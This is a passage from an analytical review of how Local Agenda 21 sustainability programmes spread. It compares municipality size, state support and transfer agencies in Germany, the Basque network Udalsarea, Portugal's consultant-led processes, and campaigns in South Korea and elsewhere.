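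The standstill was probably partly due to how few large places were left to join. Of the cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, 99% had started an LA21, as had 94% of those with more than 50,000. But more than a third of the municipalities in North Rhine-Westphalia had not joined, and most of those were towns of over 10,000 people, so there was still room for growth.

The count also doesn't show decline, because a municipality that has passed a resolution stays on the list even if the work stops. In a Technical University of Munich survey cited by Kern and colleagues, about a quarter of the Bavarian authorities that replied said their LA21 process had stopped or finished. Adoption rates can also rise without new adopters when municipalities merge. Brandenburg's 51 municipalities with resolutions were 4.7% of the 1,092 that existed in 2002, but 11.7% of the 436 that remained after mergers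 at the end of 2003. Kern and colleagues attribute most of the slight rise in adoption rates after 2002 to such mergers in eastern Germany.

### The three causes

Research on how policies spread usually considers the policy itself, the channels through which others learn of it, and the capacity of those who might adopt it. Kern and colleagues set the policy itself aside. They argue that the Rio conference had introduced LA21 to everyone at once, so all potential adopters knew what it was from the start. That leaves three causes:

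1. A municipality's own capacity is the money and staff it can put into LA21. Kern and colleagues expect rich cities to start earlier than poor villages, and large authorities to be more likely than small ones to pass a resolution and act on it.
2. Political and financial support from national or state government adds to that capacity, for instance through grants.
3. Transfer agencies, like the Management Board's unit in Britain, save each new adopter from having to work everything out alone.

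The journal version, *The diffusion of Local Agenda 21 in Germany* (2007), adds a network-based explanation, closeness to pioneering cities.

Some municipalities probably did not know about LA21 from the start. Beuermann observed in 1997 that municipalities had only recently discovered that Agenda 21 concerned them. If so, a transfer agency may have made a difference simply by telling councils that LA21 existed, before advising them on how to do it.

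A municipality's size matters because LA21 needs staff to run it. In North Rhine-Westphalia, most municipalities with an LA21 resolution had an official responsible for it, and some had a whole office. In Bavaria, such officials worked mainly in municipalities with more than 10,000 inhabitants, and only the bigger cities and the counties had an office with more than one employee.

The states were the main source of outside help. Buchanan, Buguñá and colleagues (1999), in *Lokale Agenda 21 im europäischen Vergleich*, compared LA21 in six European countries and found a tendency everywhere to coordinate it regionally, most clearly in the German states. The states did not all organise this help in the same way, as their transfer agencies illustrate:

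- North Rhine-Westphalia had the first one, Agenda-Transfer, from 1996. It was an independent agency with state funding, and it advised municipalities, collected examples of good practice and built networks between local initiatives.
- Bavaria placed its agency, KommA21, inside the state's environmental protection office in 1997. The associations of local authorities helped to set it up and sat on its advisory board. Kern and colleagues think mayors and officials accepted it readily because it was part of the state government.
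- In Thuringia, the environment ministry and the municipal association founded GET Agenda 21 together in 1999. Four regional offices, which were formally non-governmental organisations, opened in the same year.

### Four states compared

Kern and colleagues chose their four states to represent different levels of adoption. The table gives their figures for July 2004 and the main forms of state support.

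| State | Municipalities with a resolution | Average inhabitants per municipality | Main state funding | Transfer agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 100% | 3,388,434 | 48 coordinators, about €600,000 a year, 1997–2000 | Office in the city government from 1997 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 63.4% | 45,586 | €0.21 per inhabitant a year, 1996–2003, and a further €3 million a year from 2000 | 1996 |
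| Bavaria | 31.0% | 5,997 | Up to €52,000 for a model project | 1997 |
| Thuringia | 17.1% | 2,371 | About €500,000 a year from 2000 | 1999, closed in 2002 |

The three large states rank in the same order on almost every measure. North Rhine-Westphalia has the largest municipalities, the oldest transfer agency and the most adoption, Bavaria is second on all three, and Thuringia is third. This order is consistent with transfer agencies and state support causing adoption, but also with municipality size alone explaining it.

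The amount of state money does not explain the order by itself. Thuringia's €500,000 a year was about €0.21 for each of its 2.4 million inhabitants, the same rate as North Rhine-Westphalia's regular payment, which was mainly meant for cooperation with developing countries. North Rhine-Westphalia did start four years earlier, however, and later added the second programme. The same sum per head also pays for much more in a large municipality. At €0.21 a head, an average municipality in North Rhine-Westphalia received about €9,600 a year, enough for part of a post. If Thuringia had shared out its money this way, instead of requiring municipalities to apply for it, an average municipality there would have received about €500. The effects of size and support are therefore hard to separate, in principle as well as in these figures, because size affects what support can achieve.

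Berlin, the largest city in Germany, was "bankrupt", in Kern and colleagues' word. Its borough of Köpenick nevertheless began the country's first LA21 process in October 1994, three years before the city funded any coordinators. By June 1998 all 23 boroughs had passed a resolution. A municipality evidently did not need healthy finances to adopt LA21, though it may have needed them to sustain it.

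Berlin counts as only one municipality, so its 100% rate is not very remarkable. Its boroughs also averaged about 147,000 inhabitants, and nearly every German city of that size adopted LA21, whichever state it was in. The 99% adoption rate among the largest cities suggests that state support made little difference to whether they joined, and mattered mainly for smaller places.

### Size or state support?

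Comparing more states helps to separate the two. The next table lists the thirteen states other than the city-states, from the largest average municipality to the smallest. Each percentage is the number of resolutions passed by July 2004 divided by the number of municipalities in 2002, before most of the mergers in the east, so a few differ from those Kern and colleagues print.

| State | Average inhabitants per municipality | Municipalities with a resolution | Counties with a resolution |
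|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 45,586 | 63% | 20 of 31 |
| Saarland | 20,509 | 65% | 1 of 6 |
| Hesse | 14,267 | 66% | 9 of 21 |
| Baden-Württemberg | 9,542 | 32% | 14 of 35 |
| Saxony | 8,134 | 9% | 0 of 22 |
| Lower Saxony | 7,755 | 11% | 17 of 38 |
| Bavaria | 5,997 | 31% | 60 of 71 |
| Schleswig-Holstein | 2,482 | 5% | 9 of 11 |
| Brandenburg | 2,375 | 5% | 7 of 14 |
| Thuringia | 2,371 | 17% | 8 of 17 |
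| Saxony-Anhalt | 2,029 | 2% | 0 of 21 |
| Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania | 1,779 | 15% | 6 of 12 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 1,756 | 5% | 16 of 24 |

Size clearly matters. The rank correlation between average size and adoption is about 0.7, where 1 means both put the states in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Much of this correlation comes from the three western states at the top, and among the other ten it falls to about 0.4.

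Adoption rates also differed widely between states with municipalities of similar size. Saxony's municipalities are larger on average than Bavaria's, but Bavaria's adoption rate was more than three times as high. Hesse's adoption rate was slightly higher than North Rhine-Westphalia's, although Hesse's municipalities had less than a third as many inhabitants. Hesse funded LA21 and promoted it through its environment ministry, so state support is a reasonable explanation for its adoption rate.

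A state's own sustainability strategy seems to have done little to increase adoption, and practical help to municipalities seems to have mattered more. Kern and colleagues suggest that it helped if a state adopted such a strategy or an environmental plan early. But only six states had a strategic plan for sustainable development, and they included Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein, where few municipalities joined, as well as Hesse and Saarland. North Rhine-Westphalia reached 63% while its strategy was still in preparation.

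In Schleswig-Holstein, only 5% of municipalities had an LA21 resolution, but nine of the eleven counties did. In Rhineland-Palatinate, two thirds of the counties had one. Kern and colleagues suggest that counties become crucial to LA21 where municipalities are very small. In that case, the municipal adoption rate understates how much of the state was taking part.

Comparing municipalities within a single state would be a better test of whether size affected adoption, since all of them could draw on the same support. Bavaria's adopters made up 31% of its municipalities but, by the state environment office's estimate, 60% of its population, because many larger towns had joined. This suggests that size had an effect that state policy does not explain. Kern and colleagues also break down Bavaria's adopters by size, but their breakdown implies about 475 adopting municipalities with 10,000 or more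 inhabitants, when the state had only about 220 municipalities of that size.

These figures share a weakness with ICLEI's worldwide surveys. The list of resolutions came from Agenda-Transfer, which presumably knew its home state best. Under-reporting could explain a few missing villages in Saxony-Anhalt, but hardly the wide gap between that state and neighbouring Thuringia.

### Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt

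The neighbouring states of Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt offer the best evidence that state support made a difference. Both had been part of East Germany and had severe economic problems. Their municipalities were similarly small, averaging 2,371 inhabitants in Thuringia and 2,029 in Saxony-Anhalt. Yet 174 municipalities in Thuringia had Local Agenda 21 resolutions, compared with only 20 in Saxony-Anhalt, which had more municipalities. Kern and colleagues attribute the gap to Thuringia's transfer agency and regional offices, and to comparatively little political and financial support in Saxony-Anhalt.

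Eight of Thuringia's 17 counties adopted LA21, but none of Saxony-Anhalt's 21 did. Counties are large enough to have professional staff, so the small size of the municipalities cannot explain this difference.

The growth in Thuringia after the agency opened also fits this explanation. By 2000, a year after the opening, 103 local authorities and regions were working on an LA21. By 2004, 182 municipalities and counties had LA21 resolutions. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that roughly 80 more joined in four years. State start-up grants could cover only seven or eight authorities a year, so at least half of the newcomers probably joined without one. Advice and encouragement may therefore have mattered more than money, although Thuringia also gave small grants for individual projects.

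But resolutions were multiplying all over Germany in these years, and some of Thuringia's growth would have happened without an agency. Like the national campaigns, the agency may also have been a response to existing interest, since the municipal association co-founded it. The effect of nearby pioneers that Kern and colleagues describe in 2007 could account for part of the gap between Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt, because Thuringia borders Hesse and Bavaria, where many municipalities had adopted LA21, and Saxony-Anhalt borders neither. That effect cannot explain Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, which reached 15% with even smaller municipalities and no neighbouring state above 11%. We would need to know what support its municipalities received to say whether the state fits or contradicts the argument about state support.

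GET Agenda 21 closed at the end of 2002, leaving the four regional offices and the ministry to advise municipalities. New resolutions had become rare throughout Germany by then, so it is hard to judge the agency's contribution from what happened after it closed.

### Berlin's 48 coordinators

In Berlin, where support for LA21 later ended, the process began with local initiatives in the boroughs, unlike in Hamburg, where the city's leaders started it. Berlin had a strong tradition of environmental and development groups, and Kern and colleagues note that many early LA21 initiatives were existing activities under a new name.

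Berlin created 48 posts for LA21 coordinators in May and October 1997, two in each of the 23 boroughs and two in a central office in the city government. The coordinators had been unemployed, and federal employment subsidies paid part of the cost. Berlin contributed 1.2 million marks (about €600,000) a year, or only about €12,500 per post. The posts were due to end after three years.

The city commissioned an evaluation before they ran out. For *Evaluation des Berliner Koordinatoren-Modells zur Lokalen Agenda 21* (1999), Fischer, Hänisch and colleagues set out to question all 46 borough coordinators, their 23 supervisors and about 40 people from outside the administration. Four in five respondents said that communication between officials and outsiders had improved, and 59% thought that public participation had increased. The supervisors were more sceptical, and most saw no increase in participation.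 The overall result may be too favourable, because the coordinators had suggested which outsiders to interview.

The coordinators did better with organised groups than with the general public. About two thirds of them, and a similar proportion of the outsiders, said that organised groups had become more involved, but 62% of the outsiders said that residents who belonged to no group had not become more involved. Trade unions, housing companies and business associations seldom took part. Fischer and colleagues suspect that these groups stayed away because they already had effective ways to lobby the boroughs, while individuals and citizens' initiatives saw LA21 as a chance to gain influence.

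The boroughs also showed little sign of having changed how they made decisions. Asked how cooperation had improved, respondents mentioned direct contact between officials and outsiders 68 times, but earlier involvement of outsiders in the administration's decisions only 14 times. Some supervisors reported that colleagues saw LA21 as an optional extra and gave the coordinators little standing because their jobs were temporary.

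Fischer and colleagues considered the temporary funding to be the scheme's main weakness. Contacts between officials and local groups depended heavily on individual coordinators, so they had to be rebuilt each time staff changed. Several interviewees warned that LA21 in the boroughs could stop if the posts disappeared without replacement. The evaluation recommended keeping the scheme with more permanent posts, at least two of them full-time in each borough.

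The city let the posts lapse in 2000. According to Kern and colleagues, most of the activities then "broke down as quickly as they had started". The city government and the boroughs each said the other was responsible for LA21 in the boroughs, and neither had the money to continue. The central office survived with three and a half posts. All 23 resolutions still stood, so the usual measure of adoption, which counts resolutions, did not change.

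The loss of the coordinators was probably the main cause of the collapse, but there were other problems. Kern and colleagues report that borough activity fell when people realised the city government was not following with decisions of its own. In January 2001 the city merged its 23 boroughs into 12, which would have disrupted local contacts anyway. Schophaus (2001), in *Bürgerbeteiligung in der Lokalen Agenda 21 in Berlin*, found that participation was falling in the boroughs and that the new city-wide process had few participants from the start, most of them professionals.

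Some work continued with lottery money. *Local Agenda 21 projects and their impact*, a workshop report by the Berlin research institute IZT, reports that lottery funds had supported 98 LA21 projects since 1999. These grants could keep individual projects going, but they did not replace the officials who had connected residents' groups with the borough administrations.

The city-wide plan took much longer. Berlin's parliament asked for one in 1999, and a forum of civic groups and officials spent over three years drafting it. In 2004 the city government advised parliament merely to take note of the draft. According to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Lokale Agenda 21*, a majority refused because they thought this did too little justice to years of work. But they also doubted that the draft could win a majority, so a small group of members rewrote it. They expanded the chapter on climate,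 added one on the economy, and revised or dropped other passages where parliament and the forum disagreed, notably on public participation. Parliament adopted the result on 8 June 2006, almost twelve years after Köpenick had begun and ten years after the date set in Rio.

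## The Basque Country and Portugal: late adopters

LA21 reached southern Europe late. In 2002, 1% of municipalities in the Basque Country, a region of northern Spain, were carrying out an LA21 plan, and under 1% of municipalities in Portugal had started one. By 2006, those shares had risen to 55% and 28%.

National governments did little to help in either place. The Basque regional government set up a network that gave municipalities money, advice and publicity, and the network still operates. Portuguese municipalities relied on European Union (EU) grants, associations of neighbouring municipalities and hired consultants. Adoption in Portugal rose to 47% by 2011, but most of the processes stalled.

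### Why Basque adoption looked unlikely

According to Echebarria and colleagues, the Basque Country had an "especially negative profile" for LA21. More than three quarters of its 250 municipalities had fewer than 3,000 inhabitants, they had little experience of sustainable development, and the Spanish government gave almost no support.

The region also had some advantages. Its municipalities averaged 8,515 inhabitants, about twice the EU average, though Echebarria and colleagues call them small. It had a strong economy, and its government had experience from an earlier network for promoting quality management. Barrutia, Aguado and Echebarria (2007) explain in *Networking for Local Agenda 21 implementation* that this experience was key to setting up the LA21 network.

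Among the German states, Saxony and Baden-Württemberg had the most similar average municipality size, yet 9% of municipalities adopted LA21 in Saxony and 32% did in Baden-Württemberg. In the Basque Country, 55% of municipalities were carrying out a plan by 2006, another 34% were designing one, and the remaining 11% were at the information and training stage.

Size still affected how fast a municipality moved. By 2006, every Basque municipality with more than 5,000 inhabitants was carrying out its plan. There are 73 municipalities of that size today. If the number was similar in 2006, only about 65 of the roughly 177 smaller ones, or 37%, were carrying out theirs.

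### What the network supplied

In 2001 the Basque president signed a "commitment to sustainability", and a regional strategy for 2002 to 2020 followed. The network, called Udalsarea 21, began in December 2002 with 16 municipalities. The Basque Government's plan for spreading LA21 combined it with training and with smaller groups of municipalities that prepared their plans together. A municipality went through roughly these steps:

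1. Ihobe, an environmental agency owned by the Basque government, gave officials information, training and methods. It also handled administration and coordination, so it served as the region's transfer agency.
2. The municipality joined a group of neighbours, called Udaltalde. Elhuyar's *Agenda 21, also underway in Euskal Herria* reports that the groups shared money and resources so that smaller members could take part. There were ten groups at the time, most of them still assessing local conditions.
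3. Consultants carried out the assessment, helped to draw up an action plan and set up ways for residents to contribute.
4. When the design was complete, the regional environment minister gave the municipality an award at a yearly ceremony. The Basque president presided and greeted each mayor in person.
5. The provincial councils and the Basque government paid for actions in the plan.

The municipalities had a say in the network's design. Echebarria and colleagues report that the organisers sought agreement at every step from the municipalities, their association (EUDEL) and the provincial councils, and argue that this made the municipalities feel they owned the process.

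The funding probably mattered a great deal, because mayors feared drawing up a plan with residents and then being unable to pay for it, which would leave them worse off than if they had never started. Sweden's investment grants also paid for local projects but had little connection with LA21 plans, whereas the Basque money paid for actions in the plans. Still, municipalities received money, training, consultants and recognition as a package, so we cannot determine from the adoption figures which parts were unnecessary.

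### From LA21 to climate plans

The network continued after LA21. It still used the name Udalsarea 21 in June 2018, when Ihobe (2018) published a document on how the network's work fitted with international policy. It later became Udalsarea 2030, after the 2030 Agenda, the UN's newer plan for sustainable development. It now focuses more on climate and energy, according to *Udalsarea 2030* (2026), a case study for the Covenant of Mayors, an EU initiative in which municipalities commit to climate action. Membership is voluntary, and municipalities renew it periodically by signing a new agreement.

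According to the case study, 226 of 252 municipalities are members and the network has grown steadily. But ICLEI Europe's *UDALSAREA 2030 (Basque Country)*, with figures up to 2022, gives only 152 members. In 2006, about 222 municipalities were designing or carrying out an LA21. That figure counts municipalities working on a plan, not network members, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two, but the three figures are consistent with a decline after 2006 and a later recovery.

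A regional law of 2024 may have helped the recovery. It requires the 73 municipalities with more than 5,000 inhabitants, all of which had voluntarily adopted LA21 by 2006, to draw up a climate and energy plan. It only encourages smaller municipalities to do so, alone or jointly. By 2025, about 130 municipalities had a plan or were preparing one, up from 55 in ICLEI Europe's earlier count. At least 57 of the 130 must be smaller municipalities, which is about a third of all the smaller ones. That share is far below the near-complete participation in LA21, although a climate and energy plan is also a more technical document.

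The Basque government put €72.5 million into local sustainability work between 2007 and 2025, or about €1.70 per inhabitant a year. This is several times what North Rhine-Westphalia spent on LA21, though the Basque figure also covers subjects such as soil protection and air quality. The total starts in 2007, after the rapid spread of LA21, so it excludes the cost of that spread. Even with this support, the Covenant of Mayors reports that municipalities, especially small ones, still lack staff, technical knowledge and money.

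### The isolated, supported and connected framework

Echebarria and colleagues built a general explanation of LA21 adoption from the Basque case and earlier research on other countries. It borrows from marketing and treats a council rather like a customer. The council adopts LA21 if it expects more value from it than from the alternatives, where

perceived value = perceived benefits − perceived costs and risks.

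The costs include at least one full-time expert and the money to write and carry out the plan. The risks include disappointing residents and creating local winners and losers. Other organisations can raise the value by adding "complements" such as training or grants. The three processes in the framework differ in what higher levels of government (provincial, regional or national) add.

In an isolated process, LA21 is left to the municipality. Echebarria and colleagues first propose that LA21 will not become widespread this way, because the municipalities likely to adopt it are unusual. They are large and autonomous, with experience of social and environmental work, an open style of government, a committed individual and a left-wing or progressive council. Some of the evidence for this profile is thin. An Italian survey found that centre-left governments had promoted 72% of LA21 processes,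 but this doesn't show that they were more likely to do so unless we know what share of all municipalities the centre-left governed.

The second proposition is that help from anyone other than higher levels of government is not enough either. Echebarria and colleagues doubt that EU funds, ICLEI's methods and meetings, and pressure from residents' groups on their councils could spread LA21 throughout a country. They give the example of Portugal, where higher levels of government offered nothing and LA21 was "virtually nonexistent".

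In a supported process, higher levels of government provide leadership, money, staff or knowledge, but coordinate their help poorly. According to the third proposition, such support brings in municipalities that lack the ideal profile but still does not make LA21 general practice. Some bodies may offer nothing, contact with municipalities may be weak, and there may be too much of one kind of help and too little of another. In Spain, for example, local, provincial, regional and national governments each developed their own sustainability indicators. The province of Barcelona made a considerable effort to support municipalities, but the regional and central governments did not match that effort.

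The fourth proposition is that LA21 becomes widespread through a connected process, in which a region or country brings all the relevant organisations into one network from the start, keeps them in close contact and obtains long-term commitments that benefit them all. Setting up a network is harder than announcing a grant, so municipalities can take a network as a sign that support will last.

### What one region can establish

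Echebarria and colleagues acknowledge that their direct evidence on networks comes from one region and that they relied on published research for the rest of Europe. They also use the Basque case to support the idea of a connected process, although the same case inspired that idea. All three researchers worked at the University of the Basque Country, and the Basque government, which led the network, helped fund the study. These limitations don't make their account wrong, but they make evidence from elsewhere more important.

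The framework's main conclusion, that general adoption "can only be achieved" with a comprehensive and dense network, is also too strong. Adoption was almost complete in Sweden and in England and Wales too. Echebarria and colleagues explain Sweden's adoption by its unusually capable municipalities and strong support, which implies that there is another route. Counting the British steering group as the right kind of network would require a definition so flexible that it would fit almost any success. The Basque case better supports the narrower claim that a well-funded regional network can achieve high adoption even where most municipalities are very small.

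The same group later tested its explanation with data from Basque municipalities. *Determinants of Local Governments attitude towards Local Agenda 21* (Barrutia, Echebarria and Aguado, 2011) found that a council's view of LA21 depended on key individuals, its openness to public participation and the networks created by higher levels of government. *Greening regions* (2012) covered eight years and found that enthusiasm for LA21 also increased where municipalities took part in decisions and helped create the tools. These studies can help explain differences within the network, but they cannot show what would have happened without it, because the whole region had access to it.

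Two members of the group, Echebarria and Barrutia, have since conceded in *Factors affecting the attitude of local authorities towards Local Agenda 21* that it is "not entirely clear" which features a network needs to succeed. All three had already warned in *La Agenda 21 Local en Europa* (Echebarria Miguel, Barrutia Legarreta and Aguado Moralejo, 2007) that a network may spread a tool that is not the best available and then make it harder for members to move to a better one.

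### How LA21 spread in Portugal

Portugal was a poor example for the second proposition. Echebarria and colleagues relied on a study from 2000, and by the time their article appeared, more than a quarter of Portuguese municipalities had started an LA21.

In *The Lifecycle of a Voluntary Policy Innovation*, Pinto, Macedo and colleagues (2015) traced this growth by searching the websites of all 308 municipalities instead of asking officials, who might exaggerate. They checked the results against press reports, plans, accounts and academic work. They included schemes that did not use the name LA21 if they covered social, environmental and economic matters together, and excluded purely environmental plans.

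They found only three municipalities that had started by 2002: Cascais, Oeiras and Odivelas. All three were near Lisbon, and each had more than 100,000 inhabitants. Then adoption rose quickly, in two phases:

| Period | New LA21 processes | Outside funding | Launched within a regional network | Outside team involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | 82 | 48% | 63% | 95% |
| 2007–2011 | 59 | 59% | about half | 83% |

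Portuguese municipalities averaged 34,272 inhabitants, slightly more than Swedish ones, so small size cannot explain the slow start. Kern and colleagues propose three causes for Germany. Portugal also lacked national support and a transfer agency, and its municipalities were short of money despite their size. Pinto and colleagues add that few politicians were familiar with LA21 or keen on public participation. They cite surveys in which only 10% of local decision-makers fully understood what LA21 was, and 39% of mayors thought decisions should be left to elected politicians.

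After 2002, associations of neighbouring municipalities filled part of the gap. They mainly applied for and managed EU grants, but they also supplied information and technical support. Universities and private companies did much of the work, usually under 24-month contracts. Pinto and colleagues also think municipalities feared falling behind their neighbours. In one council's minutes, they found an expectation that an LA21 would improve the chances of winning EU money in the next funding period.

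They call this last motive "coercion", which seems too strong a word for the hope of a better grant application. Funding was clearly important, though. In 2009, the busiest year of the second phase, 21 of the 23 municipalities that started an LA21 received EU money explicitly available for it. But such funding was not essential for everyone, since 52% of the processes started between 2003 and 2006 drew on ordinary municipal budgets.

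Portugal therefore contradicts the spirit of the second proposition, though not quite its wording. With no organised national effort, associations of municipalities, EU grants and consultants spread LA21 from almost no municipalities to 47% of them, a higher share than Germany reached with active support from several of its states. But 47% is not general adoption, and regional authorities administered the EU funds, so higher levels of government had some involvement.

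### Whether each adopter makes the next more likely

Echebarria and colleagues argue that each adoption of LA21 makes further adoption more likely, for two reasons. First, wider adoption gives LA21 legitimacy. It comes to look normal, until a council that stays out seems negligent. Second, a larger network can be more useful to each member. A council that joins late can copy existing plans and ask more neighbours for advice.

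There are signs of the first effect in Portugal. Neighbouring municipalities often started in the same year, and according to the minutes of a 2010 council meeting in Penacova, an official urged adoption because "many municipalities have already done it by now". The pattern among neighbours is weak evidence on its own, though, because regional associations launched many of the processes, and a joint grant application would bring in several neighbours at once even if none of them cared what the others did.

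The timing suggests that the effect was limited. An average of about 20 municipalities a year started an LA21 between 2003 and 2006, but only about 12 a year did so between 2007 and 2011, when there were many more adopters to follow. Without the 21 that received EU money in 2009, the later rate would have been under eight a year. Adoption then stopped abruptly, when more than half of all municipalities had still not started an LA21. Pinto and colleagues say it stopped because of the economic crisis and the reforms that the government announced in 2011, which included municipal mergers and budget cuts. Germany's growth had also stopped, without a comparable shock, when only 18% of municipalities had joined.

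In the Basque Country, adoption continued until almost every municipality was taking part. Echebarria and colleagues say the Basque president's presence added to the prestige of belonging to the network. But a council received the award for completing its own design, and the financial support was available regardless of how many others had joined. So municipalities could have had good reason to join even if existing members had no influence on them.

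### Portuguese plans after the consultants left

Most Portuguese municipalities did not get beyond planning. Pinto and colleagues divide LA21 into five steps: political commitment, a review of local conditions, an action plan, implementation, and evaluation. Of the 82 processes started between 2003 and 2006, 52% had stopped at the action plan by 2011. Another 11% had reached implementation, and 2% had reached evaluation.

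Consultants' contracts usually covered only the first three steps, and the work often ended when the consultants left. One mayor described the town's LA21 as "not dead but moribund" because the outside team was no longer available. Another blamed a lack of money. Pinto and colleagues found that 32 of the 144 processes (22%) were still active. These included Cascais and Oeiras, two of the three that had started before grants and regional associations became important.

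The true number may have been somewhat higher, because Pinto and colleagues counted a process as active only if it had an up-to-date presence on the internet, and a small municipality could be carrying out its plan without updating a website. They also found that a quarter of the municipalities with an LA21 later joined the Covenant of Mayors, against 14% of the others. LA21 may have prepared them for it, or the same councils may have been more interested in both.

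Regional associations helped municipalities start LA21 processes but apparently not continue them. About 10% of processes reached the fourth or fifth step, whether an association or a single municipality had launched them. Pinto and colleagues contrast this with Barrutia and colleagues' claim that networks also make LA21 last.

The two networks offered different support, which may explain the disagreement. Portuguese associations mainly obtained grants and coordinated the planning, while the Basque network had a permanent agency and paid for actions after the plan was written. If so, the support that helps a municipality adopt LA21 may differ from the support that helps it follow through. The comparison is uneven, however, because the researchers behind the Basque figures drew on the network's own experience, while Pinto and colleagues worked from outside, looking for traces of activity.

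### Evidence from more municipalities

Studies of larger groups of municipalities support some parts of the framework. In *Determinant factors in the degree of implementation of Local Agenda 21*, Garcia-Sanchez and Prado-Lorenzo (2008) found that economic and organisational factors were important to the progress of LA21 in municipalities across the EU. They also found that promotion by public bodies above the municipal level was "extremely effective", which agrees with Echebarria and colleagues about higher levels of government. But political factors had little relevance, which casts doubt on the idea that left-wing councils are more likely to adopt LA21.

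In *Efecto de las estructuras organizativa y política del gobierno municipal* (2009), the same two researchers, Prado Lorenzo and García Sánchez, found a more specific political effect when they looked at how councils involved the public. They sent questionnaires to 928 of the 2,277 municipalities that had signed the Aalborg Charter by April 2005, received 107 replies and used 97 in regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The factors included population, location, the main local industry, the mayor's role, the governing party and a score from 1 to 5 for how well the council's organisation suited the work.

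Organisation had the most consistent effect. Adding it to a model with only the municipality's basic characteristics raised the share of variation explained from 7% to 15% for public participation and from 12% to 20% for communication with residents. Left-wing councils used more forms of participation, but a mayor who personally led environmental policy affected only the use of working groups on particular topics. Even with every factor included, the models explained no more than 24% of the variation.

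Every municipality in the sample had already signed the charter, so these results concern follow-through. Of the 107 that replied, only 61 had a plan for public participation, while 21 had none and eight had abandoned theirs. Prado Lorenzo and García Sánchez suspect that in some countries municipalities signed merely to obtain subsidies. Only about one in nine of the municipalities they contacted replied, and more than half of the replies came from Spain and Italy, so the sample may not represent even the signatories well.

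A Spanish study offers a better test of whether adoption changed anything, because it includes municipalities that did not join. *Sustainable development as an opportunity for innovation in the management model* (2015) finds that environmental spending rose more between 2002 and 2012 in municipalities that joined LA21 than in those that did not. Comparing changes in spending removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups, such as one having always spent more. But councils already planning to spend more may also have been more likely to join, and part of the increase may have been grant money that came with LA21.

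## Outside Europe: national campaigns, and withdrawals in the United States

South Korea and Turkey had two of the best-known national campaigns for LA21 outside Europe. Environmental groups brought LA21 to South Korea, and local governments paid for it. In Turkey, an association of local authorities ran the campaign with money from the UN, foreign governments and the Turkish state. A campaign did not guarantee wide adoption. South Africa had one too, but few of its local governments adopted LA21.

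The United States never had a campaign to promote LA21, and by 2011 opponents were campaigning against it. More than a fifth of ICLEI's American member cities left between 2010 and 2012. Researchers have studied which cities left and whether they then did less about climate change.

### Counts and shares

The table gives Alebon and Klinsky's counts for seven countries and the approximate number of municipalities in each in about 2001. These totals again come from outside ICLEI's survey.

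| Country | National campaign | LA21 processes | Municipalities (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | 172 | 248 | 69% |
| Zimbabwe | No | 39 | fewer than 100 | at least 39% |
| South Africa | Yes | 20 | 284 | 7% |
| Ecuador | Yes | 13 | 220 | 6% |
| Turkey | Yes | 50 | 3,200 | 2% |
| Peru | Yes | 17 | 1,800 | 0.9% |
| Brazil | No | 36 | 5,500 | 0.7% |

Brazil's count was higher than Peru's and Ecuador's combined, but its share was slightly lower than Peru's and much lower than Ecuador's, so Brazil is not good evidence against campaigns. Turkey's count was high only for the Middle East, although its participants included large cities such as İzmir and Bursa.

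Zimbabwe's high number is harder to explain, and Alebon and Klinsky do not offer an explanation. South Africa's low number may be partly explained by its reorganisation of local government in December 2000, in the middle of ICLEI's survey. The reorganisation merged 843 municipalities into 284, which would have interrupted local plans and made lists of participants out of date. This does not explain Zimbabwe's number, but an association there may have promoted LA21 without ICLEI classing its work as a national campaign. ICLEI recorded only whether a country had a campaign, and the Korean and Turkish campaigns show how broad that category was.

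### South Korea: environmental groups and elected mayors

Korean environmental groups learned of LA21 at the Rio conference and began promoting it at home in 1993. Cha reports in *The Process of Local Agenda 21 Initiatives in Korea and the Role of NGOs* that their first attempt, in the city of Ansan in 1994, produced no plan because the local government, businesses and residents did not take part. Ansan launched a plan in 1995, and from that year the groups explained the idea to other local governments and pressed them to join.

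The groups had unusual influence. Many of their activists came from the movement that had ended military rule in the late 1980s, and respondents to a 1994 magazine survey trusted civic organisations most and political groups least. Local elections also gave mayors a reason to cooperate. According to Cha, heads of local governments wanted visible achievements to publicise, and places with an LA21 gained a reputation for being greener than those without. Some smaller towns joined under pressure from the central government or a larger authority.

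The central government gave little practical help. In April 1997 it issued a handbook on preparing an LA21, and many local governments followed it so closely that their plans looked alike. In *Present State of Local Agenda 21 Initiatives*, Kim describes the ministries' support with money, information and technology as poor, and says the ministries justified this by calling LA21 a local matter. Kim was president of the Korea Association for Local Agenda 21 and so had an interest in asking for more support.

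Local governments therefore paid, but not much. Cha reports that about 120 of them had a combined LA21 budget of $550,000 in 2000, and gives the average as $46,000. One of these figures must be wrong by a factor of ten, since the total implies an average of about $4,600. Cha considers the money too little to keep an office running, which fits the lower average better.

A national campaign probably did not cause most of this adoption. The participants formed a national council only after their first congress in September 1999. By June 2000, Kim reports, 123 of the 248 local governments had a plan and 65 were writing one. Cha puts the increase over the previous year at only 9%. The handbook may have helped earlier, since LA21 spread widely only from 1997. But the environmental groups had started before the government did, and much of the national organisation grew out of existing local work.

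Size probably mattered too. South Korea had about 47 million people and 232 local governments below the level of the provinces and largest cities, an average of roughly 200,000 people each. Nearly all German cities of that size had adopted LA21, so we would expect high adoption in South Korea even with a weak campaign.

Follow-through was much less common. Only 32 local governments had set up a secretariat for LA21, and Cha concludes that the rest were mainly interested in having a plan. Kim reports that officials often wrote the plan alone or hired experts to write it, and that nothing further happened. In some places a new mayor dropped the previous mayor's LA21.

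People who worked on LA21 were unenthusiastic. At the second national congress, in September 2000, organisers surveyed the 227 participants, most of them officials or members of civic groups, and fewer than half replied. Of the 87 who rated LA21's achievements, nine were satisfied and 26 were dissatisfied. Most saw some change in their administration's policies, but only two saw a lot. Of those who answered, 31% said that anyone regularly assessed progress.

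LA21 seems to have gone further where environmental groups had a formal role. Cha counts 130 places with a council of local government, business and civic groups, and reports that these places were active in carrying out their plans, while places without a council had no results. This contrast may exaggerate the councils' effect, because Cha was writing to show the value of such groups, and a willing local government was also more likely to set up a council. When Seoul planned a golf course inside a new ecological park on a former landfill, all the civic representatives on its green council resigned, which delayed the plan.

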